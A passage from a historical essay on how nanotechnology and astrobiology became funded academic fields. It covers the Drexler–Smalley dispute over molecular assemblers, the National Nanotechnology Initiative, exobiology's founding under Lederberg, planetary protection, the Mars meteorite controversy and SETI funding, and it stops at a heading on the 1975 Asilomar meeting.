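Drexler had defined nanotechnology by what its machines would do, while the rival definition depended only on size. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used the word in 1974 for machining surfaces to a precision finer than a nanometre (a billionth of a metre). In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for projects in nanotechnology, which it defined as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres across.

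The US government later settled on a range of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and specified that matter at this scale should have unusual properties that allow new uses. Scientists have a reason to treat this range as special. *Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) gives the example of gold, which has the same colour and melting point in a gram as in a tonne, but different ones in particles a few nanometres wide.

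The new definition changed who belonged to the field. Almost nobody was a nanotechnologist yet under Drexler's definition, but the size definition included any chemist who made small particles, even one with no opinion about assemblers. Foresight saw the danger early, and in March 1990 its newsletter complained about the "broader, British meaning" of the word.

The new meaning was so broad that it conveyed little. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila, "It's nice to have something so broad that failure is not an option." In the early 2000s, most researchers working at this scale still called themselves chemists, physicists or biologists. They used the new label with outsiders, especially when asking for money.

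Scientists also built the institutions that Foresight lacked. The journals *Nanotechnology* and *Nanostructured Materials* began in 1990 and 1992, both with academic editors and ordinary scholarly procedures. At Rice, Smalley started a programme in 1992 that trained undergraduates from six departments. It became a research centre in 1996, the year he shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, football-shaped carbon molecules. By 2000 US universities had about a dozen nanotechnology centres, and within a few years almost every major university that taught the natural sciences had a centre or programme.

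Frickel and Gross's theory would predict that the scientists had the advantage. They had an eminent leader, secure posts and laboratories full of students, while Foresight had a newsletter, a prize and an annual meeting.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Officials from several federal science agencies began meeting about nanotechnology in November 1996, and the White House's science council gave them a formal working group in September 1998. They had a good political reason to act, because Congress was doubling the budget for medical research over five years while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology programme was one way to get politicians "excited about investing in the physical science and engineering".

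Smalley and Merkle both testified at a House committee hearing on nanotechnology in June 1999. Smalley said that the country was about to enter "a golden new era". In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in a speech at the California Institute of Technology. He recalled that Feynman had asked there, more than 40 years earlier, what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one.

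Feynman's talk had been largely forgotten until Drexler cited it in a 1981 paper as the origin of his own idea. Clinton therefore used a history that Drexler had done much to create to launch a programme that would not fund Drexler's work. The title of the initiative's brochure, *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, resembled Foresight's own language. One physicist admitted to Granqvist and Laurila that researchers who wanted the money had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler".

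### From borrowing to exclusion

In April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech, *Wired* magazine published an essay by Bill Joy called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had spoken at Foresight's 1989 conference. He warned that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity, and he wanted some research to stop. Drexler's "grey goo" scenario, in which self-copying machines escape and consume everything on Earth, frightened people most.

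Scientists ignored Joy at first, then began to argue with him. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* in November 2000 that "the research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe." Scientists had recently seen public opposition keep genetically modified food out of much of Europe, and feared that nanotechnology might be next. The alarm grew when *Prey*, a thriller about a murderous swarm of tiny machines, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on new technology, published a critical report that drew on the futurists' concerns. Prince Charles also expressed concern.

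The scientists responded by calling the founders' ideas fiction, much as the Edinburgh anatomists had questioned whether phrenology was science. A writer at *Scientific American* had already compared Drexler's work to Jules Verne and H. G. Wells in 1996. But the founders' ideas were hard to distinguish from the scientists' own promises, which sounded similar. López compared *Engines of Creation* with a volume on improving human performance, edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation. He found that both used science-fiction storytelling techniques to get from what laboratories could do to a transformed world. He thinks all science depends on narrative to some extent, so he did not conclude that either book was bad science.

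Scientists also tried to shift attention to whether nanoparticles already in laboratories and products might harm people who breathed them in, which toxicologists could test. At a House hearing in April 2003, the Rice chemist Vicki Colvin spoke about the health and environmental effects of such particles. Peterson and Kurzweil also testified, and Granqvist and Laurila judge that the futurists' long-term risks dominated the hearing. According to the House Science Committee, Peterson suggested that the technical community study whether nanotechnology's more ambitious possibilities were feasible.

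Eight months later, no futurists attended the main government meeting on the subject, according to Granqvist and Laurila. The NNI held this workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology in Arlington, Virginia, from 3 to 5 December 2003, and Roco and Bainbridge edited its official report, *Nanotechnology* (2005). A preliminary agenda, *Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), lists talks on quality of life, ethics and law, and an invitation to Senator John Warner to give a "vision" speech at dinner. Granqvist and Laurila say the report largely dismissed the long-term risks that concerned the futurists. It concentrated on nanomaterials, inequality and education. They don't say whether the organisers turned any futurists away or didn't invite them.

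Foresight had been founded partly to warn about the dangers of nanotechnology, but it now tried to recover its standing by saying less about them. It had already replaced "nanotechnology" with "molecular nanotechnology" and then "molecular manufacturing", because, as Peterson put it in 1998, "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding". In January 2004 she told members to expect more emphasis on the technology's benefits. She and Drexler also thought Foresight had to play down self-copying machines if it wanted people to take it seriously. By October 2005 its stated mission was to ensure "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology".

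### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley set out his objection about fat and sticky fingers more fully in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that an atom in a chemical reaction responds to all its neighbours, so a machine would need a finger for each of them to control the reaction fully, and the fingers would not all fit.

Drexler replied in an open letter. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's weekly magazine, printed it in December 2003 with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

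Drexler said Smalley had attacked a straw man. As Drexler had told Garfinkel in 1990, assemblers would not work by handling single atoms. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) already positioned reactive molecules without what he called "Smalley fingers".

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot build anything that water would destroy. He added that living things do not make steel or crystals of silicon. If Drexler wanted enzyme-like chemistry without water, he was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley overstated this, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents.

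In his next letter, Drexler described a system more like a factory than a cell, with conveyors, computers and positioning devices, and no enzymes or roaming swarms of robots. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until they collide. In Drexler's "machine-phase" chemistry, a device would hold two molecules in the best position to react and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. The device would not need fingers to control the atoms inside each molecule because those atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. He referred readers to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for the calculations.

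In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would usually cause a reaction but seldom the right one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made "a very, very short list", and that any others would require a tool very like an enzyme, surrounded by liquid. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had read 30 essays on nanotechnology by Houston schoolchildren, and nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible.

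The two men agreed on more than the tone of their letters suggests. Both accepted that mechanical fingers could not build things atom by atom, and that enzymes showed precise molecular construction was possible. They still disagreed about how many useful reactions a machine could carry out just by positioning molecules, without a liquid, and how often it would make mistakes.

Chemists could have investigated this by studying one reaction at a time. The magazine printed a diagram of one of Drexler's proposed reactions, in which a tool adds carbon to a structure, twists to break one bond and pulls away to break another. Neither man discussed it in his letters. Smalley wrote that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler "implicitly" agreed that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Drexler mostly referred to his book and did not work through an example.

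The magazine's format probably encouraged this. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, call such publications "para-scientific" media, which are closely tied to scientific journals but also try to reach other readers. They argue that Drexler and Smalley both used the magazine to draw the boundaries of the field, and that such publications also used them. Journalists turned complicated uncertainties into two opposed positions because controversy attracts readers, and the result influenced policy and research agendas.

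The printed feature supports much of this. Its introduction has Drexler and Smalley "square off" over whether assemblers are "physically possible", a yes-or-no question. It would have been more useful to ask which reactions might work and how anyone could check. The format also gave Smalley the last word, in his own profession's magazine. However, the quarrel predated the feature. Drexler had already published his open letter, and Smalley had been making his objection in public since at least 1997.

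### What Congress did with the question

The exchange appeared on 1 December 2003. Two days later, on the day the Arlington workshop opened, the president signed the bill that gave the national programme a legal basis.

In May the House of Representatives had passed a version of the U.S. Congress' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) that would have had the National Academy of Sciences study Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing within three years. The study would examine the state of the technology, identify the main scientific obstacles, review relevant research and seek a consensus on whether the idea was feasible. If it was, the reviewers would estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda. Drexler asked Smalley in both of his letters to support an independent review of this kind.

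The final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. Chemists could already make molecules do this. A trade newsletter, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly*, compared the study to asking whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

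The change was deliberate. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003), a partisan collection of reactions to the law, quotes a journalist's interview with Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group. Tinker said the alliance had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House's feasibility study was "troublesome". The alliance wanted the government to focus on technologies that would have a market within about 15 years.

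But the law still covered the dangers the founders had warned about. The same section required a study of responsible development that included self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. Another section required the programme to consider the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Reviewers therefore had to consider rules for self-replicating machines even though Congress had dropped the study most likely to show whether anyone could build them.

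The law authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It also required research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, and in 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society. David Guston, who had coined the term "boundary organization", directed the one at Arizona State University. His group studied how scientists and the public could discuss a technology early enough to influence it. The group placed social scientists in laboratories, and in 2008 it helped run citizens' forums around the country on using technology to enhance people.

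The centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied how people judged the risks of nanotechnology, how the industry was developing in different countries, and how the field began. Neither centre was responsible for finding out whether an assembler could work. Patrick McCray, a historian at the Santa Barbara centre, later wrote a book in which Drexler was a main character. By then established scholars were treating Drexler as part of the field's history.

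### The technical question today

The Academy's review did consider Drexler's proposal, despite the change of wording. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* shows that its committee worked from the final law. In its 2006 report, the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speed or error rates of such manufacturing systems. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. The report did not give Drexler the endorsement he wanted, but it also did not support Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible.

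Later experiments have made parts of the idea look more reasonable. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester described a molecular machine in which a ring moves along a thread, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. It works slowly and in solution, so it resembles a ribosome more than a factory. Other researchers have used the tips of scanning microscopes to make and break particular bonds in single molecules on a surface. In 2016 three chemists won a Nobel Prize for designing molecular machines. One of them, Fraser Stoddart, had given a keynote at a Foresight conference in 1995.

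None of this comes close to a machine that could build a wide range of products, let alone copy itself. Drexler was right that position can control some reactions, and Smalley's list has grown. We still don't know whether it could ever be long enough for a general-purpose factory.

### Correction or appropriation?

Drexler's supporters tend to think that scientists took the word "nanotechnology" from him, along with the money it attracted. In The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, Adam Keiper argued in 2004 that without Drexler nobody would have heard of nanotechnology. He thought politicians had voted billions of dollars because they believed in molecular manufacturing, and that the companies now mocking it were selling stain-resistant trousers. He quoted a congressman, Michael Burgess, who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". The alliance's lobbying and Smalley's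 debt to Drexler's book also support this view.

The physicist Richard Jones thinks this story is too simple. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, Jones (2011) points out that the main branches of nanotechnology existed before the label and had achievements of their own. Physicists were already studying electrons in tiny semiconductors, and chemists were making fine powders and new forms of carbon. Britain had a government nanotechnology programme from 1988. In his view, political and cultural forces imposed the nanotechnology project on scientists more than scientists created it, and researchers relabelled their work once there was money for it. Jones took part in these arguments and says his account is personal. He also thinks it is a serious mistake to leave Drexler out of the history, as some popular accounts have.

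The other reading is that scientists corrected an error. Chemists know from experience how often reactions go wrong, and it was reasonable to expect the person proposing a revolutionary machine to show that its basic steps would work. By 2003 Drexler had been promoting his idea for 17 years and had calculations but no working device. Smalley made his objection in 1997, before there was a national programme, which counts against the suspicion that he only wanted to protect the field's funding.

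But it is hard to call Drexler's exclusion a correction if few people had checked his work. Drexler told Smalley that *Nanosystems* had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", while Jones writes that its technical details had gone largely unexamined. If Jones is right, neither Drexler nor Smalley could claim that scientists had reached a verdict. Smalley had a serious objection, but scientists campaigned against Drexler's version of nanotechnology only after Joy's essay had made it a threat to their public support. An industry group then lobbied against the study that might have shown whether Smalley was right.

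Drexler's warning was especially easy to drop because it depended on his proposed assemblers. A chemist who thought assemblers were impossible had no reason to worry about grey goo, and defining nanotechnology by size let that chemist join the field without considering either. Drexler had persuaded some scientists that the very small was worth studying, and many others already believed it, but he had not persuaded them that it was dangerous in the way he feared.

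## Rebuilding a doubted subject as a funded research programme

Astrobiology, first called exobiology, began with an eminent founder and a rich government patron, neither of which Drexler ever had. It also had a more embarrassing gap than nanotechnology, because nobody had found life beyond Earth. The field took about forty years to become an ordinary academic subject with its own journals, conferences and degrees. In that time it went through a disappointing search for life on Mars and changed its name.

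### Lederberg's warning

On 6 November 1957, a month after the first Sputnik, Joshua Lederberg had dinner in India with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. A lunar eclipse was due that night, and they wondered whether the Soviet Union would celebrate the fortieth anniversary of its revolution by exploding a nuclear bomb on the darkened Moon. *The Living Universe* (Dick and Strick, 2004) begins its account of exobiology's founding with this conversation. Dick and Strick are historians of science, and NASA paid for part of their research.

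The next month Lederberg sent memos to prominent scientists and to the US National Academy of Sciences. He feared that one of the superpowers would crash a rocket on the Moon for prestige and scatter earthly microbes and organic chemicals there. Scientists who later found traces of life would not be sure where the traces came from. In another early text, he pointed out that people would be able to contaminate the Moon several years before they could bring back a sample.

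The Academy took up the matter within weeks, and an international committee called CETEX began drafting advice. According to Time's *To Keep the Moon Virgin*, the committee hoped the first rockets would circle the Moon without landing and later ones would land only in limited areas. It also urged anyone who went to Mars or Venus not to release living organisms there.

NASA was founded in 1958, the year Lederberg won a Nobel Prize for his work on bacterial genetics. He had already interested NASA's first deputy administrator in contamination. The Academy set up a board to advise NASA, and Lederberg led its panel on extraterrestrial life. The panel met as two groups, one initially at MIT and the other at Stanford, where Lederberg had just moved. He explained in his *Memo on Initial Interest in Planetary Quarantine* (1976) that he had wanted two groups because he disliked flying across the country.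 He recruited the Nobel-winning chemist Harold Urey and a young astronomer, Carl Sagan.

In March 1959 NASA gave the Yale microbiologist Wolf Vishniac $4,485 to start building a device that could detect microbes in the soil of another planet. By mid-1961 it had awarded Lederberg's own group $380,640. Lederberg was advising NASA on a field he had named while receiving its money to work in it. In 1963 NASA spent about half as much on the life sciences as the National Science Foundation did.

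This is close to what Frickel and Gross would predict. Lederberg was a high-status scientist impatient with his older colleagues, and he had access to money, jobs and places to recruit. NASA paid for young researchers to spend a year or more in its laboratories, and graduate students met the field's leaders at small meetings on the origin of life.

### Simpson's objection

The best-known attack on exobiology came in 1964 from George Gaylord Simpson, a leading expert on fossils and evolution. In his book *This View of Life*, quoted by Today in Science History, he called the field a curious development because "this 'science' has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists!" He also joked that its members were ex-biologists.

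In an article in *Science* the same year, Simpson also argued that evolution depends on a long chain of particular causes, and that humans would not exist if any of them had been different. He thought it very unlikely that another planet had repeated the chain and produced anything like us. The online encyclopaedia daviddarling.info quotes him describing the search as "a gamble at the most adverse odds with history".

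The argument about humans has little bearing on microbes, which NASA planned to look for on Mars. Exobiologists agreed that they had no specimen, but Lederberg thought that firm evidence either way would tell biologists a lot about evolution on Earth. That was a good reply to the charge that the question was unscientific, though it did not show that the search was worth the money. NASA later spent about a billion dollars on the Viking missions to Mars. According to Dick and Strick, Simpson worried that such projects would take money from biology on Earth when his own kind of evolutionary biology was already losing ground to molecular biology.

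They also think exobiologists proved him partly right by concentrating on Mars. If the aim was to learn what life needs, a systematic programme would have compared as many planets as possible, including lifeless ones. Researchers had instead staked much of the field's reputation on finding life on Mars.

Lederberg had defined exobiology to include the origin of life on Earth, so researchers had work they could test and publish even if no life existed elsewhere. NASA paid chemists to work out how the first biological molecules might have formed, and geologists to look for older and older fossils. Its grants also supported Carl Woese, who discovered that a large group of microbes, the archaea, are as different from bacteria as we are.

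By the mid-1970s exobiologists had a journal and an international society, as academic fields usually do. The journal began in 1968 as *Space Life Sciences* and became *Origins of Life* in 1974, after a new editor insisted on dropping the articles about weightlessness. Researchers founded the society in 1972. That year the Caltech biologist Norman Horowitz organised the nomination of Stanley Miller, famous for making amino acids from simple gases in a flask, to the National Academy of Sciences. Horowitz saw the nomination as a test of whether someone in such a new field could get in, and Miller was elected in 1973.

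Other academics were less welcoming. NASA wanted to develop a life detector invented by Gilbert Levin, a sanitary engineer without a doctorate, and asked Horowitz to join the project. Horowitz told Lederberg that NASA wanted a professional biologist to give the device "status with the scientific community and with themselves". Vishniac already had that status but lost some of it. After NASA dropped his experiment from Viking to save money, he applied to the National Institutes of Health and heard unofficially that his proposal had received low priority because he had been "'NASAing' around".

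### Contamination rules

Meanwhile, Lederberg's warning had given exobiologists practical work, because they could help engineers find out how to sterilise a spacecraft without ruining it. NASA started a planetary quarantine programme in 1963, and an international committee on space research formed its own panel on contamination, which included Sagan and Vishniac.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty made the principle binding. New Space Economy's *A History of Planetary Protection* (2025) quotes Article IX, under which states must explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and prevent extraterrestrial matter from causing harmful changes on Earth. In 1969, NASA quarantined the astronauts returning from the Moon and their rocks, although most researchers thought it extremely unlikely that the Moon had microbes.

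Exobiologists disagreed about this second danger, which they called back contamination. In a 1960 memo Horowitz compared space probes to the voyages of Columbus. He assumed that Columbus had brought syphilis to Europe, and argued that Europeans would still have let him sail if they had known what else they would gain. He worried that an embargo on bringing samples back to Earth would delay the most valuable research, and that talk of plagues would scare the public into losing interest in space.

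Aaron Novick of the University of Oregon replied angrily that syphilis might have killed nearly everyone in Europe, in which case stopping Columbus would have been a good idea. He wrote that a disaster was very unlikely but could be large enough to make the expected harm worth preventing. People have since used the same reasoning about asteroid impacts and mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Lederberg thought that with a little patience, scientists could get the samples safely.

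Horowitz had fewer objections to sterilising outgoing spacecraft, at least at first. Exobiologists had a selfish reason to support it, since a contaminated spacecraft could ruin their results. That self-interest probably explains much of Lederberg's success. Chemists could drop Drexler's warning and keep the rest of nanotechnology, but nobody could properly search Mars for life without worrying about contamination.

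From 1986 to 1993, John Rummel managed NASA's exobiology research, was its planetary protection officer and served as programme scientist for its search for alien signals, according to a curriculum vitae published by the SETI Institute (2019). The first two posts made him responsible for both funding the research and enforcing the rules on it. NASA separated those two posts in 1993.

### A new name and a meteorite

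The two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976 and found no organic matter in the soil. Levin took the result of his experiment as evidence of life, but most scientists disagreed. Exobiology stagnated for much of the next two decades.

The revival of exobiology began with a budget crisis, more than a year before the famous Martian meteorite made news. In February 1995 a NASA planning paper proposed that the Ames Research Center in California, the home of exobiology, should give up its life and planetary sciences. Ames managers prepared to hand the work to other centres. Lynn Harper, an acting division chief, argued that Ames should instead present its odd mixture of specialties as a strength, because together they could be used to study life in the universe.

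Ames made this case to senior officials at a weekend meeting in March. Wesley Huntress, the head of space science, liked the plan but not its title, "Life in the Universe", and suggested "astrobiology". In May NASA made Ames its lead centre for the subject. The new name covered more than the old one, including planet formation, the later evolution of life and its future beyond Earth. That gave many more scientists a reason to join, much as the size definition had in nanotechnology. But astrobiologists kept the founders' questions at the centre and didn't disown Lederberg.

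News of the meteorite followed in August 1996. ALH84001 was a 1.9-kilogram rock from Antarctica whose chemistry showed that it came from Mars. A team led by David McKay at NASA's Johnson Space Center had found organic molecules and small globules of carbonate inside it. The globules contained grains of magnetite like those some bacteria make, and tiny shapes that looked like fossil microbes.

McKay and his colleagues admitted that each finding could be explained without life, but argued that life was the best explanation for finding them all together in such a small space. This reasoning is sound only if the individual clues favour life at least a little, or if their combination would be surprising without it. The organic molecules were poor evidence because they are common in meteorites and in the gas between stars. The team's better argument was that the minerals normally need incompatible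 chemical conditions, so without life only an unlikely series of events would put them side by side.

NASA handled the announcement with some care. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, questioned two of the scientists for about two hours. He also persuaded William Schopf, an expert on ancient microbes, to explain at the press conference why he didn't believe them. But a leak made NASA hold the event nine days before *Science* published the paper, and reporters focused on a picture of a worm-like shape that no reviewer had assessed.

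Critics made a strong case against the claimed fossils. The shapes were far smaller than any known cell, and a National Academy panel concluded that a living cell could hardly be smaller than about 200 nanometres across. By November 1998 McKay had accepted a size limit that ruled out every object pictured in the original paper. Others disputed the magnetite evidence and the temperature at which the globules had formed. In 2022 a team led by Andrew Steele reported that ordinary reactions between water and rock on Mars could have made the organic matter.

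US agencies responded to the dispute by funding research, with $2.3 million for work on the rock by late 1998. George Cody of the Carnegie Institution told *Science* that he believed none of the evidence for life but that it had been "the biggest boon for space science". Most experts rejected the claim, but it helped the field by giving them something to test.

### The Astrobiology Institute

NASA could not hire enough people at Ames to do all this, so it decided on a "virtual" institute, in which universities and laboratories would compete for five-year grants and work together without relocating. NASA received 53 proposals by Dick and Strick's count, or 52 by the NASA Astrobiology Institute's. In May 1998 it chose eleven teams: five at universities, three at independent research institutes and three at NASA centres. They shared about $4 million in the first year.

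Astrobiology had funding before it was an established discipline. When the teams' leaders met in Washington that June, the institute had no director and no agreed definition of astrobiology. Bunk reported in *Astrobiology Makes Debut Under NASA* that many of the leaders had never met. In 1999 Goldin appointed Baruch Blumberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hepatitis B virus, as director. Blumberg had no background in exobiology, but he could lend the institute his reputation and had already led a NASA workshop on genetics in space.

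The teams also trained people, which Frickel and Gross consider more useful than holding conferences. The University of Washington started the first graduate programme in astrobiology. Researchers founded two journals, *Astrobiology* and the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. More than 350 people attended the first astrobiology science conference in 2000, and 700 came to the second in 2002.

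By then NASA was spending about $40 million a year on astrobiology. Dick and Strick give roughly this figure for the institute in one place and for the whole programme in another. It more plausibly covers the whole programme, since the institute had fifteen teams that each received about $1 million a year.

Such dependence on one patron was risky. The NASA Astrobiology Institute's report for 2005–06 describes a 50 per cent cut to the astrobiology programme. NASA had already collected and reviewed proposals to replace four teams whose grants were ending, but put off choosing any. The institute's lead scientists protested in *Astrobiology Serves NASA and The National Interest* (NASA Astrobiology Institute, 2006). In 2007 Alan Stern became NASA's head of science and, on his first day, gave the institute $1 million towards four new teams (NASA Astrobiology Institute, 2007), so one sympathetic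 official could evidently reverse part of the cut.

| Year | Teams | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 11 | about $4 million for the institute |
| 2001–02 | 15 | about $40 million, probably for all NASA astrobiology |
| 2007 | not given | $14.9 million for the institute |
| 2008 | not given | $16 million for the institute, $25.3 million for three other astrobiology programmes |
| 2009 | 14 | not given |

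The figures for 2007 and 2008 come from Billings, who wrote about the programme for NASA. In January 2009 the NASA Astrobiology Institute counted about 700 researchers at some 150 institutions. A National Academies panel reviewed the institute and found that it had brought the life sciences into NASA's programmes and helped start astrobiology programmes around the world. The panel asked for better measures of what the institute's teams achieved, and thought the institute had not yet fulfilled its potential for collaboration between disciplines, which was its main purpose.

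NASA announced in November 2018 that it would replace the institute with looser networks of researchers, saying the field had matured. SpaceNews reported that some scientists were worried. In a statement that NASA Watch reprinted in *NASA’s Astrobiology Program Evolving to Meet the Future*, NASA promised that total spending on astrobiology would not change and noted that Congress had made the subject one of the agency's formal objectives in 2017. The institute closed on 31 December 2019. NASA has since run five networks, on subjects such as early Earth and planets around other stars, and offers separate grants to large teams.

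### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

Astrobiology's new respectability did not extend to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, in which astronomers mostly use radio telescopes to listen for artificial signals. SETI had begun as part of the same enterprise, and the Academy had held a meeting on it in 1961, but politicians found it easy to mock. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's small SETI programme his "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending, and in 1981 he persuaded the Senate to cut off its funding for a year.

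SETI scientists acted as a movement seeking credibility might. Sagan talked to Proxmire, and the Academy's ten-year plan for astronomy recommended a search. NASA restored the programme in 1983 at about $1.5 million a year and spent almost a decade building receivers. It began listening on 12 October 1992, after a Senate subcommittee had requested the duller name "High Resolution Microwave Survey".

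In September 1993 Senator Richard Bryan proposed cancelling the survey's $12.3 million in funding. He complained that NASA had changed the name to avoid an earlier cut, and said that "The Great Martian Chase may finally come to an end". The Senate agreed, 77 to 23. Cutting a small programme with few contractors was an easy way to look thrifty, and the same Congress kept the $2.1 billion space station. The vote was not a judgment on the science, which the Academy had already endorsed.

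Simpson may have had some influence too. The abstract of IEET's 2012 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary Contingency and the Search for Life Elsewhere*, credits his argument about the improbability of humans with contributing to the most serious opposition to SETI. His influence is hard to confirm because Bryan and Proxmire mostly talked about money and little green men.

The scientists moved to the SETI Institute, a non-profit near Ames, and resumed the search in 1995 with donations from Silicon Valley founders. Astrobiologists mostly left them out. At the first astrobiology science conference, SETI appeared only on a few posters, which Dick and Strick take as evidence that government funding can shape a field. NASA managers who remembered the 1993 cancellation had good reason to keep the search for alien signals out of a new programme.

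SETI later regained some NASA support. The SETI Institute joined the Astrobiology Institute in 2003 with a team that worked on astrobiological questions other than SETI. In 2018 NASA held a workshop on "technosignatures", or observable traces of technology. In 2020 it gave a grant to a group led by the astrophysicist Adam Frank to study what industrial pollution or solar panels on a distant planet would look like. Astronomers can look for both in the same starlight that might reveal oxygen or methane, so the new term made SETI look like an extension of normal astrobiology.

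### Messages and extinction

Some astronomers want to send messages to extraterrestrials as well as listen for theirs. In February 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a symposium on the idea at its annual meeting in San Jose. Douglas Vakoch of the SETI Institute supported sending messages, and the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin spoke against it. Brin and more than twenty others, including Elon Musk, signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message.

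Supporters of sending messages to other stars argue that radio and television have already revealed us to any civilisation advanced enough to harm us, and that if every civilisation only listens, none will hear anything. Critics reply that a powerful beam aimed at a star is detectable much farther away than stray broadcasts, and that nobody can take it back. They also object that a few astronomers shouldn't make this choice for everyone else. Whether our broadcasts have already revealed us is partly a matter of calculation, but the answer depends on how large a telescope the aliens have.

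The statement was not binding. Vakoch left to found an organisation for sending messages, and in 2017 it transmitted one towards a star about 12 light years away. Lederberg's side had won a treaty within ten years, with the help of the space agencies that controlled the only rockets. Many more people have access to a transmitter, and no treaty governs what they may send.

Extinction became a topic in the field through an equation that Frank Drake, a pioneer of SETI, wrote in the early 1960s. It estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect. Drake multiplied the rate at which suitable stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life begins, and finally by *L*, the average time for which a civilisation remains detectable. If we combine everything before *L* into *R*, the number of new civilisations per year, then *N* =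 *R* × *L*. If a new civilisation appears every ten years, there are about 10 at any time if each lasts a century, and about 100,000 if each lasts a million years.

Hearing nothing might therefore mean that civilisations are rare or that they don't last. Researchers who want to estimate *L* have to ask what could end a civilisation. In a 2016 paper in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, Adam Stevens, Duncan Forgan and Jack O'Malley-James discussed what a telescope might see after a distant civilisation destroyed itself. Their scenarios included nuclear war, engineered disease and Drexler's grey goo.

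In 2021, Drexler and three colleagues at Oxford published a paper in *Astrobiology* on how long the main steps in evolution should take. They used a statistical model to argue that some steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, would usually take longer than a planet like Earth remains habitable. If they are right, intelligent life is rare because it seldom evolves, and our failure to detect other civilisations is weaker evidence that civilisations are short-lived. The model assumes that we can use the few dates we have from Earth's history to draw conclusions about planets where intelligent life never evolved, so its conclusion is far from secure.

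In such journals, a paper on human extinction can contribute to an old problem about *N*, so its authors don't need to persuade anyone to found a new field. Astrobiology as a whole resembles a risk movement only in its first decade, when Lederberg drew attention to a neglected danger and won rules and money. Since then, most astrobiologists have worked on the search for life and treated preventing contamination as a technical duty. People who worry about extinction or alien contact publish and speak in astrobiology's venues but don't run the field.

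### Checking claims of life

False discoveries can cost a field its reputation even if it has no confirmed ones. In 2010 NASA held a press conference about a Californian bacterium that could supposedly use arsenic in place of phosphorus in its DNA. Other laboratories soon failed to confirm the claim. *Science* retracted the paper reporting it in July 2025 because the experiments did not support the main conclusion, but did not allege misconduct. The authors objected.

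In 2021 NASA scientists proposed a seven-step scale for assessing claims of life beyond Earth. Researchers first detect a possible sign of life, then rule out contamination. Later steps require them to rule out non-biological explanations and find independent evidence. The scale makes it harder to present a first detection as a discovery, though its use is voluntary.

In April 2025 a Cambridge team led by Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of dimethyl sulphide in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b. On Earth, this gas comes mainly from marine microbes. Within weeks other astronomers reanalysed the same telescope data and found no convincing evidence of the gas.

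In September NASA described a Martian mudstone in which its Perseverance rover had found organic matter and spots of iron minerals. One of the minerals was probably greigite, an iron sulphide that McKay's team had also reported in the meteorite. Both microbes and non-biological chemistry can produce such minerals. NASA's acting administrator called the find the closest anyone had come to discovering life on Mars, while the agency's scientists used the term "potential biosignature" and referred to the scale.

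NASA also presents exobiology and astrobiology as one continuous history. The graphic history by Voytek, Billings and Gronstal (2026, in *Astrobiology*), now in its second edition, commemorates fifty years of the two together, counting from 1960. The mudstone sample is still on Mars, so scientists can't examine it with the laboratory instruments they used on the meteorite. Anyone who brings it back will have to follow rules meant to guard against the danger that Horowitz and Novick argued about in 1960.

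## Expert meetings that advise governments

Lederberg's warning about contamination became policy quickly, partly because one American agency both paid for the research and flew the spacecraft. But biologists work in thousands of laboratories under many governments, so advocates of biosecurity have to persuade officials to write rules and scientists to follow them. These advocates have usually started by holding a meeting of experts.

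### Asilomar in 1975

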